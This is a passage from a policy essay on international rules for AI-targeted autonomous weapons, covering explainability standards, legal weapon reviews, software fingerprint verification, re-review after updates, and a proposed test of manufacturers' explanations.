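Turkey asked for "adequately" or an equivalent, and gave "sufficiently" and "to the extent feasible" as examples. "To the extent feasible" is not equivalent, because it would require less explanation for networks that are harder to explain. If nobody can find out why the howitzer munition's network gives a harvester 0.91, no further explanation is feasible and the munition passes.

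"Adequately" is better, but only if the rule specifies what the explanation must be adequate for. Australia's purposes were to inform human judgement and ensure compliance with humanitarian law, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of that afternoon. The ICRC proposes a similar standard for using a weapon, under which the user must be "reasonably satisfied" that the attack will not be indiscriminate. A rule with such a purpose can be applied to particular cases. A commander could be reasonably satisfied that an attack with the howitzer munition would not be indiscriminate over an empty desert that resembles the test range, but not over farmland at harvest time.

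### By design or in the circumstances of use

The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons with unexplained effects has two parts, one covering a weapon's design and the other its use in particular circumstances.

Under a ban by design, each weapon is either permitted or forbidden, and a state can decide which before buying thousands of units. But the decision depends on where the state expects to use the weapon. The ICRC reads existing law to mean that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature unless its users can comply with the law in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. A state could approve the howitzer munition by stating that it expects to use the munition only over desert.

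A ban on use would apply if a commander launched the Harpy munition over farmland, but it could permit Harpy elsewhere because it depends on the mission. Its weakness is that it applies only when somebody is about to launch the weapon, and by then the army may have nothing else to use.

In the December text, the prohibition on effects applied "in the circumstances of their use", and a separate paragraph contained a request that states take the rules into account in design and development. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text adopted in September no longer refers to design and development. If the future instrument follows the September text, most of the burden will fall on commanders. States that want to stop unsuitable weapons earlier should propose both bans.

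### Who checks now

At present, states check their own weapons, and some may not check them at all. States do not have to report whether they conduct legal reviews, so nobody has a reliable count. By the usual estimate, only about 20 states are known to have a regular review procedure, although more than 170 are parties to Additional Protocol I. Ukraine told the UN group that some parties to the Protocol have no review procedure and that some non-parties have effective ones.

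The draft text encouraged states to exchange information about how they conduct reviews, but only voluntarily and with exceptions for national security and commercial secrets. Britain thought this was the most valuable part of the paragraph because it could build confidence in other states' standards. The United Arab Emirates insisted that the exchange remain voluntary. Even a detailed exchange would reveal only how a state reviews weapons in general, so other states would not learn from it whether the howitzer munition had passed.

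### Checking secret software

Outsiders could check some of the rules without seeing the software. For a records rule, they could watch a test flight and check whether the log arrives. For a rule on users, they could show a crew 100 objects, ask which ones the weapon would attack, and compare the answers with the weapon's output. An effects rule needs similar tests on a larger scale. A state could let inspectors submit pictures and see only the scores.

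States would have good reason to refuse even this, since a list of pictures that fool the munition would be very useful to an enemy. They might accept inspectors from an ally or a neutral body, who would report only whether the weapon had passed.

The model rule is probably the hardest to check, though it looks simple. A munition with a neural network can look exactly like one with written criteria, so inspectors would have to see the code and know that it was the code in the weapon.

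A digital fingerprint could help investigators check whether a munition carried the approved software. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing one of the howitzer network's seven million weights would produce a completely different string, and nobody could work out the weights from it. A state could deposit the approved software's fingerprint with a neutral body. If the munition sent the fingerprint of its own software before impact, investigators could compare the two.

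A dishonest state could program the munition to send the approved fingerprint no matter what software it was running. A tamper-resistant chip that calculated the fingerprint when the munition started up would make this harder. Investigators might also recover an unexploded munition and read its memory. These measures would work fairly well between states that want to reassure each other, but much less well against a state determined to cheat.

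### When an update needs a new review

Software can also change after an honest review. The draft discussed in September called for another review if a modification had a "substantial impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets or on its anticipated effects. The United Arab Emirates supported "substantial" because states would not have to review every minor change. Britain preferred "material", which it said was more familiar to legal reviewers.

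New Zealand pointed out that a state may need a review to find out whether a modification's impact is substantial. This is a serious problem for neural networks, because only new tests can show what retraining has changed. New Zealand proposed reviewing modifications that "may affect" the relevant functions, which would cover every retraining.

The United States proposed a narrower test, under which states should review a modification that could make all use of the weapon unlawful or substantially change the circumstances in which its use is lawful. An advantage of this test is that it focuses on the limits commanders rely on. But an error introduced by retraining could change those limits, and a state would again have to test for the error before knowing whether a review was required. A practical rule would require a fixed set of tests after every update and a full legal review if the results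 got worse by more than a stated amount.

An update could give the tracking drone a network that searches for its own targets, with no visible change to the aircraft. The draft's paragraph on modifications would not apply, because it covered only existing autonomous weapons and the drone was not one before the update. The state would have to review the drone as a new weapon under the ordinary rule, but a government in a hurry might overlook that requirement. Drafters could close this gap by extending the paragraph to updates that turn another weapon into an autonomous one.

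### The danger of rewarding false explanations

Opponents of an explainability rule can object that it would reward manufacturers for plausible explanations and could make reviewers more confident in the weapon that is less well understood. A manufacturer would fail if it admitted that it did not know why its network confuses harvesters with howitzers. A competitor with an equally opaque network could pass by submitting saliency maps that highlight gun barrels, even if its method would draw much the same maps for an untrained network.

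This is a strong objection to a rule that only requires an explanation to exist, but a rule can also require the explanation to pass a test. The manufacturer would have to state what the network relies on, for example that the barrel and hull raise the score and the ground does not matter. The reviewer would then choose 100 changes to new pictures, such as removing a barrel or moving a howitzer onto asphalt, and the manufacturer would have to use its explanation to predict whether each score would fall below 0.8.

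The reviewer should choose the changes so that about half of the scores fall below the threshold. Otherwise the manufacturer could do well by always giving the same answer. Someone guessing would get about 50 right and have less than a 3% chance of reaching 60, so a pass mark of 90 would easily rule out guesswork. The test would also catch an explanation that worked only because howitzers and flattened ground always appeared together, since the reviewer would separate them.

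Opponents could answer that such a rule then relies entirely on the tests. It does rely mostly on them, though the explanation can still suggest further tests and help a commander judge a decoy. A false explanation could pass if it failed only on changes the reviewer had not thought of, so a weapon whose explanation passes should always undergo the ordinary tests of its error rates as well.

The rule should also allow a manufacturer to say that it does not know. The state could then approve the howitzer munition only for the places, seasons and targets that its tests had directly covered, and widen those limits if someone later produced an explanation that passed.
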